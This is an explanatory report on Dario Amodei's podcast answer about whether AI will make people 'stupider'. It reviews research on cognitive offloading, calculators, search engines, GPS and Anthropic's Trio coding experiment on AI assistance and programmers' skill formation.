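# Dario Amodei's answer on whether AI will make people "stupider"

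## What was Amodei asked, and what did he answer?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American AI company that makes Claude. On 24 February 2026, the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath released a long interview with him on the podcast *People by WTF*. Near the end of a discussion about careers, Kamath asked whether humans would become stupider over the next decade as they handed their thinking to machines. He raised the old worry that people become less able to do the thinking a tool does for them, and gave writing and calculators as examples. Amodei said that humans could become stupider if "we" deploy AI carelessly, and that the outcome is a choice.

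In the episode's notes, Kamath introduces himself as co-founder of Zerodha, an Indian stockbroker, and Gruhas, an investment firm, and says he spoke with Amodei in Bangalore. Amodei trained in physics and biophysics and worked at Baidu, Google and OpenAI before leaving with several colleagues to start Anthropic. He was on his second visit to India, where he also spoke at the AI Impact Summit 2026, as Outlook Business reported in *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India*.

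The fullest published record of the conversation is a transcript from The Singju Post (2026), a website that transcribes talks and podcasts. Its editors tidied the speech a little. Northeast Herald's *As AI takes over tech, Anthropic CEO urges youth to choose people-focused careers* quotes Amodei as saying that AI "can kinda generate anything", but the transcript omits "kinda". The omission doesn't change the substance of his remark, but it is a reason not to base an argument on a single small word in the transcript.

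### Careers, arithmetic and the "stupider" question

Kamath asked on behalf of his audience, which he described as Indians of 20 or 25, what they should read, where they should study and which skills they should learn. Amodei recommended work that involves relating to people. He said code, mathematics and science were becoming more AI-focused, and that AI would take over coding before the broader job of software engineering. Kamath pressed him to choose for a 25-year-old who wants "a capitalistic win in the next decade". Amodei suggested building on top of AI, working elsewhere in its supply chain, such as in semiconductors, or entering a human-centred profession. He added advice that he says he always gives, that "having basic critical thinking skills may be the most important thing to success".

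Critical thinking usually means judging whether a claim is true and well supported. Amodei recommended it for a narrower reason, to help young people avoid false beliefs and scams. He talked about AI-generated images and videos, the difficulty of telling real from fake, and the "street smarts not to get fooled". So he was recommending critical thinking as a defence against what other people make with AI. He did not say that using AI weakens critical thinking, or that practising it would protect anyone from becoming stupider, a subject nobody had raised yet.

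Kamath next asked "what muscle is AI killing?", on the premise that every innovation in history killed a core human skill, as calculators killed arithmetic and writing reduced memory.

Amodei did not accept the premise. "I'm not so sure," he said, and explained that he still does a lot of arithmetic in his head, such as working out revenue from the amount each user pays. He likes to finish such a sum without stopping for a calculator because it is then "more integrated into my thought processes". A calculator multiplies better than Amodei does, but a mental skill can still be useful if other thinking depends on it. However, one man's habit is weak evidence against Kamath's theory, and a chief executive with a doctorate in biophysics is a poor guide to how calculators affected other people.

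He then conceded part of the point, saying that people who are careless with tools can lose important skills. He gave the example of students who have AI write their essays, which he called "basically just cheating on homework". He also cited Anthropic's research on programmers, probably including Shen and Tamkin's *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026). He summarised the research as showing that some ways of using a model cause deskilling in writing code and others do not. He said "deskilling absolutely can happen" if people are not thoughtful about how they use AI, but he did not name a muscle.

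Kamath then asked a broader question: "Do you think humans will become stupider as a race in the next decade?" He began to give a reason, that we are "exporting thinking and cognition to systems". In the transcript, his sentence breaks off there and Amodei speaks next.

In a four-sentence reply, Amodei said that if AI is deployed carelessly, "then yes, people could become stupider". But he added that "even if an AI is always going to be better" at something, a person can still learn it and grow intellectually by doing so. He concluded that the outcome is a choice for companies, individuals and society as a whole. Kamath did not follow up and next asked about open-source models.

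### What the answer claims, and what it leaves out

The statement about harm contains two hedges, the condition "if we deploy it carelessly" and the word "could". Read literally, it is a weak claim, since a single careless deployment that made some people worse at something would make it true. Amodei did not promise that careful deployment would keep people as sharp as they were, and that does not follow from what he said, though many listeners will hear it that way. If skills fade simply because nobody practises them, even a thoughtfully designed tool could cause harm by being so good that practice seems pointless.

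It is also unclear who has to be careful. A minute or two earlier, talking about essays and code, Amodei had said that trouble comes "if folks are not thoughtful in how they use things", which puts the responsibility on users. In the "stupider" answer, the risk lies in how "we" deploy AI. Advice and self-discipline can address individual habits, but deployment is up to whoever designs the product or decides that a school or an office will adopt it. Both explanations could be partly right, but Amodei moved from one to the other without remarking on it.

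Amodei's point about learning concerns what people are able to do, but Kamath had asked what will happen. Adults with phones can still practise long division, for example, but that doesn't mean they will. The "even if" in Amodei's answer matters more than it seems to, because earlier in the interview he had called it "possible, maybe even likely" that AI will become better than most humans at basically everything. If it does, the things people could still learn despite being outclassed might include nearly everything they now learn in order to be useful. He didn't discuss with Kamath why people would make the effort, a question he had touched on in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

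Amodei's remark about choice depends on his remark about learning. The argument is that because people can still learn, whether they become stupider is up to them and to the companies and societies around them. That may be true, but their choices affect one another. A pupil whose classmates all hand in AI-written essays faces a different decision from one in a class where nobody does, and the school's homework rules affect both. By naming companies first, Amodei, who heads an AI company, accepted at least some responsibility. He did not say how much, or what a company that chose well would do.

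Amodei also gave no probability and mentioned no safeguard. He neither accepted nor rejected Kamath's timescale of the next decade. He did not say what would count as deploying AI carelessly, so readers can't tell from his answer whether the world is doing so now.

That last omission stands out because in the rest of the interview he usually pointed to some measure when a risk came up. On the concentration of power in a few AI companies, he described Anthropic's Long Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and appoint most of its board. On regulation, he cited SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to disclose their safety tests. He said Anthropic dislikes advertising because a model that knows its user well could exploit that knowledge, and that the danger of fakes is one reason the company makes no models that generate images or video.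 He came closest to naming a measure against stupidity near the end, when he mentioned a group Anthropic calls the "Ministry of Education". But he said this group makes videos on how to prompt models and run AI agents, which is useful but different from helping people keep the skills they would need without AI.

This was one of dozens of spoken replies, and Kamath changed the subject immediately without asking for odds or definitions, so some imprecision is understandable. But the answer cannot be tested until someone defines "carelessly" and "stupider".

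### How the press reported it

Most of the coverage left out the exchange, and the word "stupider" does not appear in the Fortune, Free Press Journal or NDTV articles. Angelo (2026) wrote about how much power a few AI companies hold in Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort...*. The Free Press Journal's *'AI Tsunami' Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026) led with Amodei's comparison of AI to a tsunami that people explain away as a trick of the light. NDTV reported the career advice.

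Kamath's notes for the episode word the question more loosely than he asked it. They describe a discussion of whether "outsourcing our thinking is going to make humans measurably stupider", although neither man had talked about measuring anything. They also describe Amodei as arguing that critical thinking is "our last real edge", when he had said that it may be the most important thing to success.

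The oddest case is Firstpost's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI may outperform humans, shares career advice* (2026), which ends with a quotation that is not in the transcript. According to the article, Amodei "concluded" that "the challenge isn't to outcompete AI" but to work out which uniquely human skills will matter most and double down on them. This would complement his "stupider" answer, but his last substantial reply in the transcript is about how well one can predict the future by extrapolating simple curves. Editing that removes filler words like "kinda" would not usually remove a whole closing thought.

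Judging by other lines in the Firstpost article, outlets most likely added quotation marks to reporters' summaries as they reused them. Firstpost puts quotation marks around a sentence about jobs with "interpersonal understanding" being more resilient than narrowly technical ones. NDTV has nearly the same sentence as its reporter's paraphrase, and so does *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's career advice for young Indians* (2026), a Moneycontrol story reposted by a blog. Firstpost and the Moneycontrol story also both quote Amodei on a massive wave seen from the shore, but the wave "builds" in Firstpost and "gathers" in the other. In the transcript, and in Angelo's report, he speaks of a tsunami on the horizon. Only the recording could settle the matter, and until someone finds the "outcompete" line there, it is safer to treat it as Firstpost's wording.

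One of these alterations turns a caveat about people being squeezed out into a reassurance. In the transcript, Amodei says that a person who does 5% of a task while AI does 95% becomes 20 times more productive, but that when AI does 99%, "it becomes harder". Firstpost quotes him as saying that at 99% the human role narrows "but becomes even more important".

### What "stupider" could mean

Neither man defined "stupider", and it could refer to several conditions that don't always occur together. Suppose two people need to work out a sum of the kind Amodei likes to do in his head, such as the total when 400 users pay 15 dollars each. One is a shopkeeper who was good at mental arithmetic at school but has typed every sum into a phone for twenty years. The other is her apprentice, who has used a phone for sums since childhood and never learned to do them without one. Both answer 6,000 at once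 with their phones and are stuck without them.

Typing the sum into the phone is *cognitive offloading*. The standard definition in psychology, which *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* takes from the researchers Risko and Gilbert, is any physical action that lowers the mental demand of a task, so setting an oven alarm counts as much as using an AI model. Offloading is not harmful in itself, and *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites experiments in which external reminders cut memory errors to a tenth or less. But it matters how much of the work is offloaded. *Outsourcing cognition* separates assistive offloading, where a reminder supports a person's own thinking, from substitutive offloading, where the tool does the thinking instead. Typing the sum into the phone is substitutive, and so is having an AI model write a student's essay.

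The shopkeeper's loss of a skill she once had is called *deskilling*. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "the degradation of previously acquired competencies due to reduced practice". The apprentice never acquired the skill in the first place, which is a failure of *skill formation*. Natali and colleagues call this "upskilling inhibition" and worry about it most for trainees, who learn by struggling with cases that an AI system may now solve before they have tried. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) calls it "never-skilling", and adds "mis-skilling" for doctors who learn an AI system's errors or biases as if they were knowledge.

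A single test without the phone would not distinguish the shopkeeper from the apprentice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes the same point about doctors and proposes comparing how quickly they pick up the skill, because someone who once had it should relearn it faster than someone who never had it could learn it. If that is right, an afternoon's practice would bring back much of the shopkeeper's arithmetic but leave the apprentice near the beginning. This prediction comes from research on memory, and nobody has yet confirmed it for doctors who use AI.

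The two people's *assisted performance* is how well they do with their phones, and their *unassisted performance* is how well they do without them. These measures can move in opposite directions. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 people copy patterns and made it harder for some of them to offload the memorising. Those people offloaded less and did worse on the copying, but remembered the patterns more accurately in an unexpected test.

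*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with AI help. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so part of that gap may reflect who asked rather than the effect of the help. The more useful result is that people's scores while using AI systematically overstated how well they later did without it.

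The difference can also be invisible in finished work. Yao (2026) observes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that a programmer who uses AI in place of practice and one who uses it to practise better can produce the same code while gaining different amounts of skill.

"People could become stupider" might mean that adults lose skills they have, or that young people never acquire them. It might mean that people can still check an answer but stop bothering to, which researchers have begun to call *cognitive surrender*. Or it might mean a decline in the general ability to reason, which is the ordinary meaning. Any of these could happen while people perform better with AI's help, so they might seem smarter at work but do worse in an exam without it.

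Amodei's examples describe different problems. A student who has AI write an essay is mostly failing to acquire a skill, though Amodei gave this as an example of losing skills. For code, he used the word "deskilling", while Shen and Tamkin's title refers to skill formation. His career advice was about checking what is real, which is closest to resisting cognitive surrender. Kamath had asked about the human race over ten years, but essays and code are particular skills. Evidence that some people get worse at them, or never get good, does not show that humanity is becoming less intelligent.

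## Did writing, calculators and search engines weaken the skills they replaced?

Kamath's premise that every innovation has killed a core human skill fits the evidence on calculators poorly. When researchers took calculators away from schoolchildren who had learned with them, most did written arithmetic as well as other children. Search engines and satellite navigation fit the premise a little better, though the harm looks much smaller than "killed" suggests. Writing, the oldest example, drew a famous complaint, but there is almost no data on its effects.

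### Writing and memory

The complaint comes from *Phaedrus*, a dialogue Plato wrote in the fourth century BC. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth shows his invention, letters, to King Thamus. In the translation on History of Information's *Socrates on the Invention of Writing*, Theuth promises that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that people will become forgetful "because they will not practice their memory", and will trust marks outside themselves instead. He adds that readers will seem wise without being so.

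Thamus is a character predicting deskilling, and he doesn't point to anyone whose memory got worse. Nobody measured people's memories before and after writing reached their society. Comparing adults today who can and can't read wouldn't settle the question either, because those who can have usually also been to school.

The nearest evidence comes from laboratory experiments on saving information. In 2015, the psychologists Storm and Stone found that people who saved one computer file before studying another remembered the second file better. In *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset* (2024), Fellers and Storm reported that writing down one list of words can also help people remember the next list. The experiments in *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) confirmed the benefit, but in one of them people remembered the saved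 words less well.

So Theuth and Thamus could both be partly right. Someone who takes notes may remember less of what is in them and more of what comes next. But these experiments cover only a single sitting, and Thamus worried about people who rely on writing all their lives.

### Calculators and arithmetic

The evidence on calculators is better because schools could have one class use them in lessons and another go without, then give both the same tests. In 1986, Hembree and Dessart statistically combined the results of more than 70 such studies in a meta-analysis. About half of the studies found no significant difference in achievement. Overall, using calculators in lessons did not harm pupils' calculating skills, even when they took the test with pencil and paper, and in most school years average pupils did slightly better.

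The exception was fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten. Average pupils who used calculators heavily that year had weaker pencil-and-paper skills. One possible reason is that children of that age are still learning long multiplication and division, so a calculator replaces the practice they need to form those skills. But one bad result among around a dozen school years could also be chance.

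Ellington's 2000 dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, pooled 53 studies, and a 2003 article based on it covered 54. Pupils who had learned with calculators did better at both calculation and problem-solving when they could also use them in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed but showed no harm overall. Ellington's work is not a fully independent check on the earlier result, since Dessart supervised the dissertation and Ellington modelled the analysis on Hembree's.

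The pupils seem to have kept their skills because teachers mostly added calculators to ordinary arithmetic lessons, so the children still learned and practised the written methods. The studies provide much less evidence about children who get calculators instead of those lessons. In 2008 the National Mathematics Advisory Panel, which advised the US government, warned that calculators would harm pupils' fluency to the extent that they kept pupils from learning to calculate automatically, according to The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up*. The panel's own review found little or no effect on skills, but it covered only periods of up to a year. Neither the review nor the meta-analyses provide evidence about adults like the shopkeeper, who stopped practising long after leaving school.

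Some educators wanted pupils to do less of certain kinds of arithmetic anyway. In 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* reported that the education researcher Marilyn Suydam and others favoured less drilling in division by three-digit numbers. They thought estimating and solving problems might be more useful, and some credited calculators with reviving the teaching of estimation, which helps people notice keying errors. A later contributor to a National Council of Teachers of Mathematics publication went further, proposing to replace written arithmetic with mental arithmetic at a time when many people blamed calculators for "dumbing down" the curriculum. If adults today are worse at long division than their grandparents, part of the reason may be that schools decided to teach less of it.

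### Search engines and facts

The best-known evidence that searching the internet affects memory comes from *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011). In one of its four experiments, people typed trivia statements into a computer that they believed would either save or erase what they typed. Those who expected the computer to save the statements remembered fewer of them. The researchers also found that people remembered where to find information better than the information itself.

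The replication that most damaged the paper's reputation repeated a different experiment, which didn't measure memory for facts. People answered easy or hard trivia questions, then named the colour of words on a screen. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colour of words related to computers, such as "Google". Sparrow and colleagues took this as a sign that people who don't know an answer start thinking about the internet. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 234 people and found no significant effect (p = 0.45, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 45% of the time).

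Sparrow objected that the replication had shown people the same words repeatedly and had changed a memory task meant to keep them mentally busy. Some words from the original 2006 experiment, such as "Altavista" and "Netscape", were also out of date. In *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, Hesselmann (2020) updated the words, showed each one once and restored the memory task. After hard questions, the 89 people in the main analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to respond to other words. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

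That result is fairly damaging to the claim about what people think of when they are stuck, but it leaves open the claim about memory, on which the evidence is mixed. The Hechinger Report describes a 2018 conference at which many researchers said they had not found that people remember deleted information better than saved information. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, offer a possible explanation. They let people practise with the computer first, and found the memory difference only among those whose practice had shown that saving worked reliably. They found it again in a second experiment across ten trivia topics.

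Nagam (2023), in *Internet use, users, and cognition*, also found this difference in a very small study of American middle-school pupils. The 20 pupils in the first part remembered about a quarter of the statements marked for erasure and about a seventh of those marked for saving. Telling them to memorise the statements had no significant effect. But the 22 pupils in the second part were not significantly better at remembering which folder a statement was in than at remembering the statement itself, so the study didn't support Sparrow and colleagues on that point.

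People probably make less effort to remember a fact when they trust a computer to keep it. This is cognitive offloading, but it isn't evidence that their memory has got worse, because Nagam's pupils still remembered more when they thought a statement would disappear. Deskilling would mean that years of searching make people worse at memorising things when they try, and none of these experiments tested that.

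### Satellite navigation and finding the way

Studies of satellite navigation come closer to testing for lasting harm, because they look at how well regular users navigate without it. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, recruited 50 young adults who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use, then had the drivers find objects in two virtual mazes without help.

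In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform into a landscape with mountains and pyramids. The drivers saw two neighbouring paths at a time and learned which one led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Drivers who had learned that an object was a little to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but those who had learned to turn left on seeing the pyramids tended to choose the wrong path. The test therefore separated drivers who had a mental map from those who had memorised instructions like the ones GPS gives.

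Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on the first trial with the new pairs. The correlation was −0.22, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. Lifetime GPS use was statistically significantly correlated with five of the 11 measures across the two mazes, including drawing a map and noticing landmarks. All five correlations were between −0.20 and −0.26, which means GPS use accounted for only about 5% of the variation between people on each measure. Heavy users took no more attempts than others to learn either maze.

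Three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on the second trial with the new pairs (correlation −0.68). But the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true link could be very strong or quite weak. On the first trial, which had shown the effect in the original study, the correlation was almost zero (0.05).

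It's also possible that people with poor spatial memory choose to use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this, noting that heavy users didn't rate their sense of direction as any worse and that greater GPS use didn't go with a drop in those ratings over the three years. But the ratings were a poor guide to performance. They had no significant relationship with results in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse with the new pairs. A driver could have a weak spatial memory, rely on GPS because of it, and still report a good sense of direction. The three-year comparison is even less help, since its confidence interval, −0.92 to 0.98, ruled out almost nothing.

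*GPS Use and Navigation Ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled 18 of them. It found that GPS use was associated with poorer mental maps and a poorer sense of direction, but 69% of the studies had a high risk of bias. The associations were weak, and GPS use was not significantly associated with the ability to find one's way to a destination, according to *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction* (Hedrih, 2024).

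How people use GPS may matter more than whether they own a device. The 249 participants in *How is GPS used?* said they used it most often to estimate journey times and traffic, and less in places they knew, so they were still finding some routes themselves. Those who relied more on turn-by-turn directions reported a poorer sense of direction and more anxiety about getting lost. This could be because skills fade without practice, or because anxious people with a poor sense of direction want more directions.

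### Is generative AI different?

Amodei was right not to accept Kamath's premise, but the effects of earlier tools may be a poor guide to those of AI. Earlier in the interview, he had given reasons to think AI is different, though he didn't return to them when Kamath asked about skills. In The Singju Post's transcript, he describes the prospect of "general cognitive tools that match the capability of the human brain". He also says that an AI model, unlike the web search of five years before, can answer a question that no website covers, and calls this "something totally new".

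A calculator multiplies, but the user still has to decide what to multiply and whether the answer looks sensible. A search engine finds pages, but the user still has to read and judge them. An AI model can work out which calculations a word problem needs, do them, check the result and write up the explanation. If pupils kept their skills in the calculator era because they went on practising, AI may put those skills at greater risk, because it lets pupils avoid much more of the practice.

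AI could also remove a benefit that people like Suydam saw in calculators. They thought the time saved on long division could go into estimating and solving problems, but AI models do those things too. The skills at stake are also closer to what most people mean by intelligence. Someone who can no longer follow or construct an argument has arguably become stupider, which isn't obviously true of someone who forgets long division.

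The usual reply is that people also thought each earlier tool was exceptional. Thamus worried about wisdom as well as memory, and people went on to use writing in place of memory in law, trade, religion and science, so AI is not the first tool to affect many fields at once. The Hechinger Report notes that in 2005 the Thomas B. Fordham Foundation, an American education think tank, complained that calculators let students "arrive at answers without thinking", a complaint someone could make about AI today.

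This is a good reply to anyone who is alarmed mainly because AI feels unprecedented. It is much weaker against the argument about practice, which depends on what the tool does and holds however often people panicked about earlier tools. The history is also less reassuring than it suggests. Nobody tested Thamus's prediction, and the question about GPS is still open. The calculator is the one clear case where the worst fears were wrong, and in that case teachers had kept teaching arithmetic. For the same protection against AI, pupils would have to keep doing some of their own reasoning and writing in every subject where a model could do it for them, including at home, where teachers can't take the tools away.

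## What did the Anthropic coding experiment behind his answer show?

Amodei cited research on AI and programmers' skills, referring to it as "some studies around code" in The Singju Post's transcript. The published study that best fits is an experiment in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), which came out about four weeks before the interview. Shen did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

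In the experiment, programmers who used an AI assistant while learning an unfamiliar tool did worse on a quiz minutes later than programmers who had learned it without AI. The AI users were not significantly faster either. But the experiment measured how well people picked up a new skill over about an hour, not whether they lost skills they already had.

### Learning Trio with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers through a crowd-work platform and paid each $150. All had at least a year's experience with Python, a popular programming language, and had tried AI coding tools. None had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do other work while waiting for something, such as data from a server. They randomly assigned 26 programmers to work with an AI assistant and 26 to work without one.

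Anthropic's summary, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), describes the programmers as "mostly junior". That is a little misleading. They were beginners at Trio, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more and only four for three years or less.

After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. The other retrieved records and had to handle missing ones. Both groups had instructions, examples and web search. The AI group also had a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which had access to their code and would write a complete, correct solution if they asked for one. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and encouraged the AI group to use the assistant.

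Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered ideas they had just used. They had to find mistakes in code, work out what code would do, and explain the principles behind Trio. They didn't have to write code, because Shen and Tamkin didn't want small syntax mistakes to lower the scores when syntax is easy to look up.

The researchers needed several attempts to keep the control group from using AI. In the first pilot, 35% of that group used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings. Without that check, the experiment would have partly compared people who used AI openly with people who used it secretly.

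### Lower scores and little time saved

The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz. The text of Anthropic's summary gives 67% for the group without AI, but the charts show about 65%. The charts are probably right, because Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The widely repeated "17%" matches the difference between 67 and 50.

The gap is fairly large, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.738, and is statistically significant (p = 0.01). Adjusting for how quickly people finished the warm-up made almost no difference. But 26 people per group is too few for a precise estimate. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large. A pilot with 20 people had produced an effect of 1.7, which shows how much results from small groups can vary.

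The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more mistakes of their own to fix. The median programmer in that group ran into three errors during the task, compared with one in the AI group. Some were mistyped names, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as forgetting to make the program wait for a result. Fixing those misunderstandings meant learning something that the quiz then tested.

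This is the same argument about practice that applies to calculators. It is plausible but still a hypothesis, because the researchers had not planned to compare types of question and did not vary how many errors people encountered. Some of the AI users thought they had missed something. One wrote "I feel like I got lazy" and admitted to reading the introduction to Trio less closely than usual.

More surprisingly, the experiment didn't clearly show that AI made people faster. People with AI took about 23 minutes on average and people without it about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). The assistant could have written both programs for them, but some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. The averages may also understate the time AI saved, because everyone with AI finished both programs, while four people without it ran out of time. Their group's average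 would have been higher if they had been allowed to continue.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, pointed to another reason. Many AI users retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it, which took longer and didn't improve their quiz scores. Goedecke calculated that the other AI users were about 25% faster than the group without AI. This is a reasonable objection to citing the experiment as proof that AI doesn't save time. But 25% isn't a fair estimate of the saving, because those users may have been faster programmers to begin with.

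The finding on speed is also out of date. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It had only weak evidence of how much, partly because many developers refused to join a study that required them to work without AI. If today's tools save a lot of time, programmers face a trade-off between speed and learning, whereas most of those in the experiment gave up some learning for very little gain in speed.

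Goedecke also argues that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by doing more tasks. The experiment's figures allow a rough check. The AI group's average score was about 77% of the other group's (50 divided by 65), so they would have needed to do about 30% more tasks in the same time to make up the difference. At their average speed, they could have done only about 9% more. This estimate is crude, because a second task may repeat the lessons of the first and people can get some quiz answers right without having learned anything. A much faster tool might let people do enough extra tasks to learn more overall, though it would also leave them with less to work out for themselves.

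### Six ways of using the assistant

Results within the AI group varied widely around the average. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns by what they asked the AI and how much of the work they did themselves.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Asked for the code and used it as their answer | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
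| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then ended up handing over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the assistant check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code together with an explanation of it | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
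| Generation-then-comprehension | Got the code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighting each pattern's score by the number of people in it gives an overall average of about 51%, close to the reported 50%. The 12 people in the three low-scoring patterns averaged about 33%. The 12 in the three high-scoring patterns averaged about 69%, slightly above the group that had no AI. The high scorers were also no slower, taking about 23 minutes on average compared with 24 for the low scorers.

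These groups add up to 24 people, but 26 had the assistant. One person's screen recording was missing. Shen and Tamkin don't explain why the other person isn't in a group, but they may not have fitted any of the patterns.

The experiment can't prove that AI does no harm to people who ask it to explain things, because the assistant was assigned at random but the programmers who got it chose how to use it. The people who kept asking it to fix their code may have done so because they were lost, and someone who is lost will probably do badly on a quiz with or without AI. The people who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them alone, which suggests that they were already good programmers.

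If stronger programmers did tend to choose the high-scoring patterns, the fair comparison for their 69% is with the stronger programmers who worked without AI. Those programmers presumably averaged more than 65%, which was the average for everyone who worked without AI, including weaker programmers. So AI may have reduced the scores of even the people who used it thoughtfully.

The groups are also tiny. Only two people got code first and asked questions afterwards, and if one of them had scored 30 points lower, their average would have fallen from 86% to 71%. According to the blog smbadiwe, the experiment was big enough for its main comparison, but the patterns are "interesting hypotheses, not findings". Anthropic says its analysis does not draw a causal link between the patterns and how much people learned.

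Other research makes the hypothesis more believable. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists three more studies in which people who had AI do more of the work learned less, though they too had chosen how to use it. AI doesn't always reduce learning on average. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) contrasts the Trio experiment with a trial in which people given an AI assistant did better on a later test taken without it.

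### What critics said

Many people on social media used the experiment to mock the AI industry. jenniferplusplus's *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* describes the reaction as "howling laughter about how AI makes you stupid" and calls the study weak but interesting.

One weakness is that participants took the quiz straight after the task. SICPers' *Opinionated Read*, a critical blog post, asks what would have happened if they had taken it a day or a week later. The gap might have shrunk if both groups forgot most of what they had learned, or grown if what people work out for themselves lasts longer. The participants also had little reason to learn Trio. They earned the same fee however well they did, and the researchers had told them to hurry. Someone who needed Trio for a job might have studied the assistant's code more carefully. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge both problems and say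 researchers should ideally follow people for months or years.

SICPers also complains, fairly, that the paper does not name the coding platform or give the assistant's exact instructions, which would make the experiment hard for other researchers to repeat. A less convincing objection is that the least experienced programmers worked much faster with AI without scoring significantly lower. There were only four of them, two in each group, so almost no difference in their scores could have been significant.

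Engineer's Codex, a website about software engineering, objects that the quiz left out writing code, the skill AI helps with most, so the experiment may have missed the biggest loss. Shen and Tamkin had already argued that remembering exact syntax will matter less as AI writes more code, while people will still need to understand code and find mistakes to supervise it. That is a sensible reason to test debugging, but without a test of writing code, the experiment can't show whether the AI users would have been worse at writing a Trio program by themselves.

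### Later experiments with programmers

Several experiments later in 2026 addressed related questions, though none of those described here repeated the Trio tasks. The most similar is *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). Its 35 participants, who included students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then secretly put mistakes into both programs and asked the participants to find them.

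On average, people worked through their own code 20% faster than code they had produced with AI, and found 11% more of the mistakes. They had produced programs significantly faster with the chatbot. As in the Trio experiment, those who relied heavily on AI and engaged little with the task understood less. Because everyone tried both methods, the main comparison doesn't depend on whether one group had better programmers. But Oertel and colleagues measured how well people understood a particular program, not whether they had learned a new skill.

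*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which many programmers now use. An agent edits the user's files directly, so the user mostly gives instructions and approves changes. Anthropic had predicted that agents such as its Claude Code would affect learning more than the chat assistant in the Trio experiment did. Balepur and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only general help and very short snippets, so this second group had to write or adapt most of the code.

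The students with the agent built the game faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code (d above 0.8). When they then had to add features without the agent, they did not do much better than the others, despite starting with better code. These results fit Anthropic's prediction but don't quite test it, because the chatbot in this experiment would not write whole programs, whereas the Trio assistant would on request. An agent and an ordinary chatbot might therefore differ less than these results suggest.

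A third experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), found that students with ChatGPT performed better but retained less. They considered 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% among students who had Google instead. Smaller experiments have been less consistent. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 21 people that found no major difference in understanding between those who used AI and those who didn't.

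Together, these experiments make it unlikely that the Trio result was a fluke. But they still don't show that participants became worse programmers, since a person can fail to understand one program without losing skill in general.

### What Anthropic's own engineers said

Amodei spoke of "studies", so he may also have been thinking of Anthropic's research on its own staff, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. The participants already knew how to program, so any loss of ability would be deskilling.

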